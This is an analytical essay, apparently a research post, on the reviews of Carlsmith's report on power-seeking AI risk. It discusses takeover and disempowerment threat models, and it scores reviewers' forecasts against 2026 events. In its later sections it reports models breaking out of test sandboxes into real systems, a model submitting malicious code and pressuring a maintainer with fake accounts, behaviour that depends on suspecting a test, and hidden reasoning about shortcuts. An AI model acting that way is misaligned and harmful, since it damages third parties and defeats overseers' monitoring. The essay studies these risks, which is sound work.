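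Kokotajlo made the same complaint about multiplication. Lifland extended it with the idea of a "win condition" from strategy board games, where players often ask which position would make victory nearly certain. He thought Carlsmith's readers would imagine one dangerous system and ask whether people could stop it, when safety requires a lasting situation in which nobody deploys such a system. For example, if 20 developers each had an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all 20 would avoid it is only 36%.

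Carlsmith answered that the chance of reaching a very good future depends on too many other things, including wars and human misuse of AI. Lifland replied that the future needn't be very good, only stable enough to avoid catastrophe. Carlsmith agreed that the report could have put more emphasis on the need to reach such a state. Lifland's objection seems to me better than the general charge of fallacy, because it raises a point that readers of the six premises are likely to miss.

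### Who would keep a rogue system in check?

Aschenbrenner thought Carlsmith had underestimated competition. In his review form for Open Philanthropy, he described human society as a collection of "depraved agents" who keep one another in check. Amazon is very powerful and doesn't share humanity's overall goals, but laws and markets more or less direct it towards them. He was worried about China, which he called a misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, but other countries limit what it can do. He expected an APS system to face similar resistance, including from other AI systems. If it started to cause havoc, the US Navy could intercept chip shipments, and missiles could destroy its data centres.

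Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems helps people only if they and the tools they control remain among the serious competitors. Humans compete with one another constantly and nobody rules the world, but this has not given chimpanzees any power. He imagined several powerful AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold one another in check while humans became too weak to compete with any of them.

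He saw two ways this could happen. People might learn to build aligned APS systems as capable as the misaligned ones without too high an "alignment tax" (the extra cost or lost ability from making a system safe). Or they might rely on other advantages, such as narrower AI tools, control of computing and existing armies. He thought these advantages would work only temporarily, at best, if AI kept improving, and he guessed that this was his main disagreement with Aschenbrenner.

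Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith also disagreed about whether many AI systems would fail together. Aschenbrenner found it implausible that American and Chinese military systems, designed to fight each other, would both turn out misaligned and jointly deceive everyone. Carlsmith answered that the systems wouldn't have to cooperate. If nobody has discovered how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. He added that anyone who uses one misaligned system to fight another also has to control the defending system while giving it enough resources to win.

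Carlsmith's example shows that competition alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that people would end up like the chimpanzees. Unlike chimpanzees, people design their potential competitors, own the data centres and have armies. Aschenbrenner's argument also exposed an assumption that planning systems would beat narrower tools at hacking, research and strategy. Carlsmith agreed that this assumption was worth stating openly and questioning. If it is false, he wrote, that would be "a big source of comfort", and it would also weaken the Incentives premise.

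Levinstein returned to the subject in 2023, raising the possibilities that aligned AI systems might act as a check on misaligned ones and that people might hand power over to AI systems. Armies and missiles are little help against a system that people have chosen to put in charge. Such a handover is awkward for the report because Carlsmith wrote mostly about AI systems taking power, though he had discussed people who knowingly use risky systems because they are so profitable.

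Soares criticized the report from the opposite direction, arguing that people would waste any warning they got. He called COVID-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics and bet that governments still wouldn't end risky experiments on viruses. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling but pointed to the strong public reaction to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought that if a rogue AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, countries might threaten to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that this might be enough but didn't expect it to happen, because he thought few systems would be capable enough to do such damage yet too weak to finish the job.

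Carlsmith used almost the same argument against Aschenbrenner, who had suggested that a frightening failure might lead to a worldwide moratorium. Carlsmith doubted that many systems would be capable enough to frighten everyone without also being capable enough to win. Yet his 40% for Disempowerment implies that people keep control in 60% of the cases where misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage. The two positions are in some tension, though they are compatible, because a trillion dollars of damage could be far less than it would take to stop a whole industry. Carlsmith told Soares he had been thinking of revising the Disempowerment premise to connect very costly failures more closely with total loss of control.

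### Words that could mean several things

Garfinkel thought the term "permanent disempowerment" needed clarifying more than anything else in the report, because it was the main outcome Carlsmith was trying to predict. He thought human extinction clearly counted, as did an AI government that imprisons everyone. He was less sure about the world in *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson in which emulated human minds run the economy. Carlsmith said the answer would depend on whether the emulations count as human and on how far people had intended the change. If people lost their power through a series of voluntary trades, but most of them wouldn't have wanted the result on reflection, he considered that an edge case that could matter in practice.

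Garfinkel also couldn't tell whether to imagine one disaster or many small losses over the years. Carlsmith admitted that he would like to be clearer about this. He put most weight on two possibilities: a few AI systems gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, or many systems around the world separately gaining power within perhaps five years. He was more optimistic about slower versions, because people would have time to notice and coordinate.

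The probabilities depend on how disempowerment is defined. Garfinkel imagined an AI that rules much as a kind dictator would, leaving people about as free as they are now. Carlsmith was inclined not to count this as disempowerment if people could still direct large resources as they liked. This narrower definition makes Disempowerment harder to satisfy and leaves little room for doubt about Catastrophe, to which he gave 95%. A reviewer who used a broader definition could expect the same future and still reasonably give Disempowerment a higher probability and Catastrophe a lower one.

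Garfinkel questioned the word "system" as well as "planning", over which he and Carlsmith talked past each other. He noted that thousands of people and many computer programs helped develop the International Space Station. If AI takes over work like this, he expected it to involve many separate parts, none of them able to do the whole job. The danger might then come mainly from how people connect the parts, rather than how they train each one. Studies of large institutions might be more relevant than comparisons with human psychology, and keeping people involved at certain points might work better. Carlsmith called this "an important and useful point". He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicts its behaviour by imagining a very powerful human will often be wrong. He still didn't want to restrict the report to unified systems, since readers might conclude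 that modular ones were safe.

Garfinkel had a similar concern about the word "objectives." He observed that a couch potato makes plans and understands power but mostly stays at home playing video games. He worried that talk of objectives makes readers imagine something much more single-minded, like an object with thousands of rockets strapped to it that will fly off if one is slightly out of place. Carlsmith repeated that even unambitious people will take power when they can get it easily, and he thought the relevant question was whether developers could build an equally harmless system that far outperforms people at science, strategy and hacking. But he granted that some excellent scientists are a bit like couch potatoes, and he listed confusion about objectives among the most likely ways the report could mislead readers.

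### One error and many gaps

Some of these objections identify an error, either a step that doesn't follow or a fact that is wrong. Others ask for a missing argument, and many are disagreements between people who know the same considerations but weigh them differently.

By this standard, the objections described here uncovered one true error. The robot with the fire exit shows that faulty objectives don't generally lead to power-seeking, at least when the fault is a missing restriction. The objection about the link between costly failures and total loss of control nearly uncovered a second, but Carlsmith might have given that link too little weight without making a logical mistake. None of the objections showed that he got a fact wrong, misquoted a source or made an arithmetic mistake.

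Extensive reviewing turned up only one error. This isn't very surprising, because Carlsmith hedged most of his claims and presented the numbers as unstable personal judgements. The reviewers were more useful in finding gaps. They showed that he needed a direct argument for power-seeking, a clearer account of disempowerment, and some reason to think that planners would outperform narrower tools. He could have filled these gaps without agreeing with anyone's probability estimate. More argument was less likely to settle whether governments would learn from a disaster, because he and Soares already knew each other's examples.

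### What unpaid commenters had already said

Open Philanthropy got some of the best objections for free. Most of them came in a thread on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, where Carlsmith had also posted the draft in April 2021. Months before the first reviews appeared, Kokotajlo proposed a quick check there on Carlsmith's 5% estimate. He put the chance of APS systems by 2035 at 60%, and the chance of catastrophe if they arrived by then at about 50%. With that 50%, even someone who gave only a 10% chance of APS systems by 2035 would get a 5% chance of catastrophe from those early systems, and the figure for 2070 should be significantly higher. Carlsmith disputed the 50%, since he didn't think early arrival implied very rapid progress afterwards. The check was still a good one, and it made the point about correlation concrete, because early arrival leaves less time for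 research, fewer warning shots and less chance for governments to prepare.

Another commenter made a standard referee's complaint about missing literature. Carlsmith had treated AI systems largely as black boxes produced by a search process, and the commenter said he had neglected work on systems designed to have little or no incentive to seek power. Carlsmith conceded that he hadn't reviewed all of this work and might have missed reasons for optimism.

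The AI researcher Alex Turner pointed to his mathematical work on power-seeking, which later became central to Thorstad's objection. A reader questioned whether Turner's definition of power matched the ordinary idea, since a student who takes a gap year keeps more careers open than one who goes straight to college, yet most students who know what they want will go to college. Turner replied that the answer depends on how much the student values the future, and the two argued at length about whether the definition would still work if the world were described in great detail.

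Other comments were less critical. One reader admitted being "already inclined to agree with pretty much everything". Another, commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, liked the focus on "power-seeking" and thought the term clearer than "influence-seeking".

Commissioning mainly brought in people who thought the risk was lower and had the patience to explain why. The most persistent critics in the open threads, Kokotajlo and Bensinger, thought 5% was too low, while Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Thorstad thought it was too high. The form also made reviewers consider the parts of the argument that didn't interest them. Kokotajlo's review added less because his main argument was already public, but it did give a credence for each premise.

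Private criticism may have affected the text more than either. Soares suspected that Carlsmith added the three-premise version because Soares and his colleagues had complained about the multiple-stage fallacy in an earlier draft. If he was right, the clearest revision in response to this objection came before anyone published a review.

### A higher estimate in a familiar text

Open Philanthropy had told reviewers that their answers would help improve the next version. When Carlsmith posted *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* on arXiv in June 2022, ten reviews had been public for six months. The paper keeps the same six premises and credences, and it still defines an APS system by the three parts that several reviewers had found unclear. It also repeats, word for word, Carlsmith's main reasons for doubting Alignment Difficulty, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment, which Kokotajlo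 had copied into the LessWrong thread in 2021.

In a footnote, Carlsmith concedes that readers may understand individual premises differently, but he says that the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment seems "less ambiguous in meaning". This looks particularly odd because Garfinkel's review had picked out disempowerment as the concept most in need of clarification. In the acknowledgements, Carlsmith doesn't mention the commissioned reviews or thank most of the reviewers.

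The most important change is a note, dated May 2022, that his estimate had risen above 10%. It appears in the abstract, in the introduction and at the start of the chapter on probabilities. He doesn't give a reason in any of the three places or specify which credences had changed, and the old credences, which multiply to 5%, are still in the report. Readers therefore have less information about where he changed his mind than about where any reviewer who completed the form disagreed with him.

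Greater confidence that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 cannot by itself explain the full increase, since even certainty would have raised Carlsmith's total only to 7.9%. At least one other credence must also have gone up, unless he had come to expect more catastrophes outside the six premises. Raising Disempowerment from 40% to 78% would have been enough, and he had told Soares he might revise that premise. Earlier arrival of APS systems could also have raised several credences together, as Kokotajlo had argued. Carlsmith did not confirm either explanation in the paper.

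The median overall probability in the ten reviews that Carlsmith published in December 2021 was 2%, but he raised his own estimate, which had been 5%. He may have found Soares and Kokotajlo more persuasive than the other reviewers, or he may have changed his mind for reasons unrelated to the reviews.

The argument changed little in Carlsmith's 2025 chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*. Thorstad later took the six premises directly from that chapter and described the 2021 version as slightly expanded. The chapter's definition of misaligned behaviour is also nearly the same as the one on the reviewers' form. Keeping the structure made the versions easy to compare and let later writers keep criticising the same argument. But Carlsmith also kept premises whose boundaries his reviewers had found hard to draw.

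In May 2026, *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* (Bouchard 2026) urged organisations in the effective altruism movement to pay for outside reviews. Thorstad asked in the comments what they would do if the reviews were negative. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had commissioned many academic reviews of its better-known reports, but "there wasn't always action taken on those reviews". Bouchard replied that commissioning reviews and ignoring them would be pointless.

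Thorstad didn't name Carlsmith's report, and the remark fits it only in part. Carlsmith answered his critics in detail. His later admission about the missing argument for power-seeking shows that he kept thinking about one of their main complaints, but it also suggests that the gap was still there in 2022. If "action" means rewriting the weak passages, he seems to have done little. But because the reviews are public, readers can compare Garfinkel's robot example with the claim it undermines, even if Carlsmith never revises that claim.

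### Thorstad's longer argument

Thorstad developed his objection in two papers, each much fuller than anything a questionnaire could hold. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad splits instrumental convergence into three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
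- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Carlsmith's argument depends on the last claim, and Thorstad thinks most of its defenders have supported only the first. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system would have to care remarkably little about such things to accept the end of human control in exchange for more power.

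Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, considers whether ordinary misalignment could produce such a system. A system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but harmless. He accepts that training can go wrong in stranger ways. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. But he expects capable systems trained on varied material to make fewer mistakes of this kind. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

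A chatbot's answer is weak evidence about its motives. Thorstad's own 2024 paper distinguishes understanding that an act is wrong from being moved by that fact, and the answer is mostly evidence about understanding. The kind of system Carlsmith worried about, which behaves well because it knows people are watching, would give the same answer.

Thorstad's criticism of the mathematical arguments is stronger. Turner and colleagues had tried to show that most possible goals favour keeping options open. They defined the power of a state *s* roughly as how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

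Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best plan starting from *s*, and R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now. The formula subtracts R(s) so that only future rewards count. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards, and E is the average over possible goals. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

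Turner and colleagues proved that if one state gives access to all the futures available from another, or to equivalent ones, the first state has at least as much power under most ways of reassigning the rewards. A shut-down agent has only one future. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that can shut down or enter one of two rooms. It values shutdown at 3 and nothing in either room at more than 2, so it shuts down. But if we swap the 3 with the value of a state in one of the rooms, the agent will enter that room. There are more states in the rooms than in shutdown, so most swaps that move the 3 lead the agent away from shutdown.

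Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that it predicts what a trained agent will do. In his example, he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each additional crime increases the number of ways to rearrange his values so that he becomes a criminal. But it doesn't make him more likely to become one, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random. Garfinkel made nearly the same point with the toy car in 2021, observing that extra routes don't make the car harder to train.

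Thorstad's second example, Dreamland, imagines that engineers replace the single shutdown state with a huge closed network of harmless states, in which the agent does things like counting sheep. By the same theorem, most possible goals would favour entering this network and never leaving. If real agents behaved like this, engineers would have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

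In 2024, Thorstad applied a similar criticism to an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares. In that model, an agent divides its resources among regions of the universe and is willing to drain regions it doesn't care about. He thinks results like this come from assumptions about what the agent values and owe little to the general usefulness of power.

None of this shows that AI systems won't seek power, and Thorstad doesn't say it does. Carlsmith's story about a system that hides its aims during training doesn't depend on the theorems, because it describes a particular way training could reward the wrong motives. Thorstad accepts that systems might have reasons to conceal bad goals, but he wants an argument that training would produce goals bad enough to make the concealment catastrophic.

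## What did the reviews get wrong or miss, judged from late 2026?

Timelines is the premise that can best be checked against events. It will come true once people can build APS systems at an affordable price, but nobody can call it false until 2070. By December 2026, AI systems clearly had two of the three APS properties and arguably had the third. If we count the premise as true, several of the more sceptical reviewers forecast it poorly. The premises on which the reviewers disagreed most are still unresolved.

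### Have APS systems arrived?

Advanced capability is the hardest of the three properties to judge. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith wrote that a system should beat the best humans at a powerful task and more or less fully automate it. He measured power by the world of 2021 and told Garfinkel that he wanted a system to count even if everybody had strengthened their defences by the time it arrived.

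His list included scientific research. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (October 2026) published the proof, with a computer-checked version, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Hacking, also on the list, brings power more directly. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, reported that both models took over its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. However, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

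The main reason for doubt is the phrase about full automation. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept an AI-written change. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. A system that fails about half the time has not automated engineering. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, which implies it had not arrived yet.

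The other two properties are easier. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if we can predict its behavior by treating it as one. It can wait for someone to give it a task and needs no lasting goals. He thought even various self-driving cars probably qualified. Today's agents easily pass this test. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a model that worked for 60 hours with one researcher and found a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures.

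The clearest evidence of strategic awareness comes from a test in July 2026. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. Attempting this requires a decent understanding of people.

It therefore seems fair to score Timelines as true. Readers who require full automation can treat the scores below as provisional, but the premise allows more than four decades for the remaining gap to close.

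### Scoring the first two premises

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. If the event happened and the forecaster gave it probability p, the score is:

(1 − p)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and anyone who says 50% scores 0.25.

We can score Incentives the same way, with slightly less confidence. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) counts the future spending of five companies, including some unrelated items. Not all of that money is for planners, but AI companies now compete openly over how well their models work as agents.

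| Reviewer | Timelines score | Incentives score |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Garfinkel | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Tarsney | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Lifland | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Nanda | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Levinstein | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Thorstad | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Kokotajlo | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Soares | 0.02 | not given |
| Anonymous 1 (engineer) | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | 0.00 (answer unclear) | 0.25 |
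| *Carlsmith* | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Two questions are far too few to rank anyone's judgement. Scoring Timelines early also favours people who gave high numbers, because it can only be settled early if the answer is yes. A reviewer who gave every premise 100% would have a perfect record so far. Lifland and Levinstein also had the advantage of writing later, and Levinstein's review appeared after ChatGPT's release.

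Still, the three people with the worst Timelines scores had contrary evidence available to them. Carlsmith had written that a probability below 10% seemed "weirdly confident", and Wallace gave exactly 10%. The report also cited the public forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for the first publicly known AGI was 2038.

Wallace's reason was that he suspected people would need to understand an AI system's goals before they could build an APS system at all. He also doubted that anybody would instil goals with something as crude as training data. This now looks wrong, because companies built the systems of 2026 largely by training them on data, without fully understanding the result. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. If the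 same suspicion kept Wallace's probability for Alignment Difficulty down to 30%, that figure should rise too.

A good score on one premise was evidently a poor predictor of a good score on another. The anonymous engineer had one of the best Timelines scores but thought that demand for machine learning might slow down. Thorstad scored better than Carlsmith on Timelines but worse than everyone else on Incentives.

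Asking only about 2070 also hid the disagreement that events have tested most, which was about 2030. If we count the systems of 2026 as APS systems, Kokotajlo's 50% for APS systems by 2030 has a squared error of 0.25, while the figure of about 20% that he attributed to Carlsmith has one of 0.64. On the form's question about 2070, the two are only 0.07 apart. Adding a column for 2030 would have taken each reviewer a minute.

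Aschenbrenner changed his mind more than any other reviewer. Three years after giving Timelines 25%, and after working on OpenAI's Superalignment team, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series in which he called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. The first heading in Axios's summary, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), is his advice to trust the trendlines.

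His new date could still be too early. But if we replace his old Timelines answer with 100% and keep the others, his overall probability rises only from 0.5% to 2.1%. Garfinkel's rises from 0.4% to about 1.4%. Both are still well below Carlsmith's original 5% because both men had other reasons for optimism.

### Could a frozen network plan?

The most checkable technical claim in the reviews was Garfinkel's. On the form he returned to Open Philanthropy, he doubted that a feedforward network with frozen weights could plan, however large it was and however long it was trained. But he was open to the idea that very basic recurrence would be enough, meaning that a network's state at each step could depend on its state at the previous step. He thought the most relevant evidence would be whether certain models did dramatically better with more "time to think".

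That evidence came in September 2024, when *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) introduced o1, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. o1 solved 74% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Some of the gain came from extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time. But OpenAI also varied how long o1 could think, and accuracy rose steadily with the time allowed.

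Garfinkel chose a good test, but it is hard to say whether his prediction passed. A language model produces text in small pieces, and the network makes only one pass for each piece, so it is the kind he thought could not plan. The surrounding program then adds the new piece to the text and runs the network again on the longer version, so each pass can use what earlier passes produced. If we look only at the network, o1 doesn't refute him, but if we include this loop, o1 is a system with simple recurrence that clearly benefits from time to think, which he had allowed might happen. GPT-3 already used the same loop to generate text in 2021.

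Researchers have also looked for planning within a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero without its usual search through possible moves. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the activity on the squares of those future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice, which suggests it used that information.

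*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) found something similar in a model writing rhymes. Before the model began the second line of a couplet, it activated candidate words for the end of that line, including "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line with a different ending.

Both are modest examples of planning by Carlsmith's definition, because a representation of the future helps determine what the system does now. They probably don't meet Garfinkel's definition, since a single pass offers no extra time to improve. Garfinkel's words "no matter how large" look the most doubtful. Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest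 stage of training.

Garfinkel also wrote that if planning turned out to be entirely emergent, it would probably be very hard to stop planners from developing strategic awareness in some circumstances. The planning in these models is at least partly emergent, since no engineer wrote a search procedure into them. By his own reasoning, he should have become more worried, though his case against instrumental convergence doesn't depend on this point.

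### The tool that became the agent

Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner both assumed that language models would be separate from APS systems, and neither questioned this in their exchange. In the form he returned to Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner expected people to use "human-level language models", among other tools, against a rogue APS system. Carlsmith doubted that such tools would be strong enough, and he grouped "advanced language models" with narrow AI systems that are not APS. Companies instead turned language models into the agents by giving them tools, longer tasks and more training.

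Carlsmith wrote in his report that a system like GPT-3 might do something like planning as it generated text, and that its outputs need not reveal whether it did. But he treated this as a difficult borderline case and took his main examples of planning from games and human travel. Garfinkel's examples were mostly robots, toy cars and Go. He came closest to the later systems in an aside, where he suggested imagining that Robin Hanson's emulated humans had been created by very good imitation learning.

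The mistake matters because a defender who uses a language model against a misaligned one may be relying on a closely related model, or even a copy. Large AI teams also differ from the modular AI that Garfinkel predicted. In September 2026, Anthropic described about 950 Claude agents searching DNA databases together for 21 hours. The work was divided, as he had expected, but among generalists rather than a network of specialised programs. Any fault in the model's objectives could be present in every agent.

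The legal scholar Peter Salib and a co-author discuss a related gap in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that the classic arguments for AI risk came before language models, which learn by imitating people and so tend to acquire vaguely human goals. Such a model seems unlikely to consume the solar system to recount its paperclips. But they warn that reasoning models have a second phase of training that rewards correct answers, much as AlphaZero's training rewarded winning, and that this could pull them back towards stranger behaviour.

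Carlsmith has less of an excuse than the earlier writers, since GPT-3 had been out for a year when he released his draft. The second half of Salib's argument has held up better than the first. The systems of 2026 sound human, but some have pursued tasks more recklessly than most human employees would.

Another surprise was that AI planners wrote down much of their thinking in ordinary English. Garfinkel had worried about plans worked out inside simulations that nobody could interpret. Instead, for a time, companies could watch for trouble by reading a model's notes. None of the main objections Carlsmith listed for the twelve reviewers mentions this possibility or the question of how long it would last.

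Models' written reasoning may not remain a reliable guide to their behaviour for long. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Carlsmith had given Garfinkel a similar warning, that trainers might reward good-looking behaviour produced by bad reasoning. More reviewers with experience of training language models might have turned that general worry into a specific prediction.

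Some of the reviewers' less prominent objections have held up well. Nanda complained that Carlsmith wrote as if people would weigh the pros and cons of deploying AI rationally, and said too little about their biases. Lifland thought Carlsmith's premises left out systems that nobody finds attractive to deploy but that end up in use anyway. The anonymous computer scientist wanted more attention to the links between misaligned AI and human misuse.

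### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs

In December 2025, Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether Carlsmith's estimate had done harm. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he accused Carlsmith of committing "a blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy" to reach about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that Carlsmith's report and Ajeya Cotra's forecast of AI progress represented the funder's view, and that his institute should expect grant decisions to be based on them. He asked insiders for evidence that people with shorter timelines, or with a probability of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

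Several people with inside knowledge replied on the forum LessWrong. One, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, agreed that in about 2020 the organisation's median estimate was roughly 30 years until advanced AI, with roughly a 10% chance of ruin. But this commenter thought the numbers had made little difference to technical grants, because funders usually concentrate on scenarios where danger comes early, which are easier to influence. Another called Carlsmith's paper "silly" and believed most of the staff making AI risk grants had higher estimates than his. A commenter who oversaw the funder's AI work from 2016 to 2022 wrote that a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 had been plenty to motivate urgent action.

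These recollections, often from people with a stake in the answer, make it less likely that Carlsmith's 5% controlled Open Philanthropy's budget, but they don't settle what it would have funded if he had written 30%. Open Philanthropy did promote the argument, since it included Carlsmith's 2023 version in a list of key writings by its staff. The list also includes an essay in which Cotra argues that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to an AI takeover without specific countermeasures.

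The commenters said less about the reviews, but one described expert review as a slow "last mile" in Open Philanthropy's research and mentioned Soares as a reviewer. The example was a later report by Tom Davidson, which pointed to faster AI progress. Someone who had worked on it said the basic model existed by December 2021 and Davidson spent the next year adding features, answering feedback and checking the results. The report came out two months after ChatGPT, when its conclusion was less surprising. Carlsmith avoided this delay by putting his draft online before anyone had reviewed it.

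Another participant thought Carlsmith's predictions had turned out a lot worse than Cotra's, but guessed that the criticism he received would have changed how Open Philanthropy saw the report. The dates give this some support. Carlsmith raised his own estimate above 10% in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. Yudkowsky still quoted the original 5%, and his main criticism had been public since 2021 in Soares's review, with Carlsmith's answer beside it. The original number seems to have become much better known than either the reviews or the correction.

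Yudkowsky also suspected that forecasters had worked out which kind of disagreement Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. A commenter replied that superforecasters had been far more sceptical than Open Philanthropy. In 2022 they predicted that the most expensive AI training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050, whereas Cotra had predicted a $1 billion run by 2025. The commenter's simpler explanation was that most of the world, including superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress.

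A reply under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* complicates Yudkowsky's criticism of Oxford in particular. In 2017, eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve showing when they expected AGI. Their median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, and six of the eight were 2035 or earlier. Garfinkel worked at the same institute when he gave APS systems, a weaker standard than AGI, only a 30% chance by 2070. Open Philanthropy could probably have found a reviewer at the institute with much shorter timelines than his.

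Another commenter on that forum defended the reports as earnest attempts to work out the truth in public, where others could challenge them. Yudkowsky answered that there are "higher things to aspire to in life besides earnest error". A third commenter pointed out that nobody can yet call the estimates of ruin bad, because the event they describe hasn't happened.

### What the break-ins can and can't settle

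Events in 2026 provided some evidence about Alignment Difficulty. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

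Three companies had similar failures within a few months. This counts against Aschenbrenner's doubt that many AI systems would fail together, although the companies had also given their models similar tasks. The misconfigured tests also support Nanda and Lifland, since no one had weighed the costs and benefits of letting these models act freely.

The evidence on Garfinkel's hope that training can give models a sense of restraint is mixed. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its own July incident, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Later models behaved better. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported that the newest model used files or passwords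 from outside a deliberately weak test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Garfinkel would expect that kind of improvement from training. But the new model also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so some of its good behaviour may depend on believing that it is being watched.

How much this should change anyone's mind depends on where they started. Suppose, purely for illustration, that incidents like these are five times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. We then multiply each reviewer's odds by five:

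| Reviewer | Alignment Difficulty before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 94% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 47% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Garfinkel's estimate would rise a lot, while Thorstad would still think the premise almost certainly false. To reach even odds, Thorstad would need evidence about a thousand times more likely if alignment is hard than if it isn't, and a handful of badly configured tests can't provide that.

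High-Impact Failures is much further from being settled. Its threshold is a trillion dollars of damage, and the UK institute said that its incident caused no harm. The break-ins are better seen as small warning shots. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes an 11-day pause in training and evaluating the company's most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet. This response is more than Soares might have expected, but far less than the worldwide moratorium that Aschenbrenner thought a really frightening failure could bring about.

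Nothing so far directly tests Disempowerment or Catastrophe. Soares's 77% and Thorstad's one in five million are both compatible with events through late 2026, and the form's deadline is still 44 years away.

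## Would journal peer review have done better?

In June 2023, Thorstad argued that effective altruists should put far more of their research through ordinary academic peer review. He described six things that journals provide and the movement's own publications mostly lack. He also criticised Open Philanthropy's commissioned reviews by name. Most of his points apply to Carlsmith's report, but experiments on peer review suggest a journal would have provided less protection than he implies.

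### Thorstad's six points

The publisher should be independent. A journal or university press has a scholarly reputation to protect and usually has no stake in which side of an argument wins. Open Philanthropy was not independent in this sense, because it published Carlsmith's draft while funding work on the danger the draft described.

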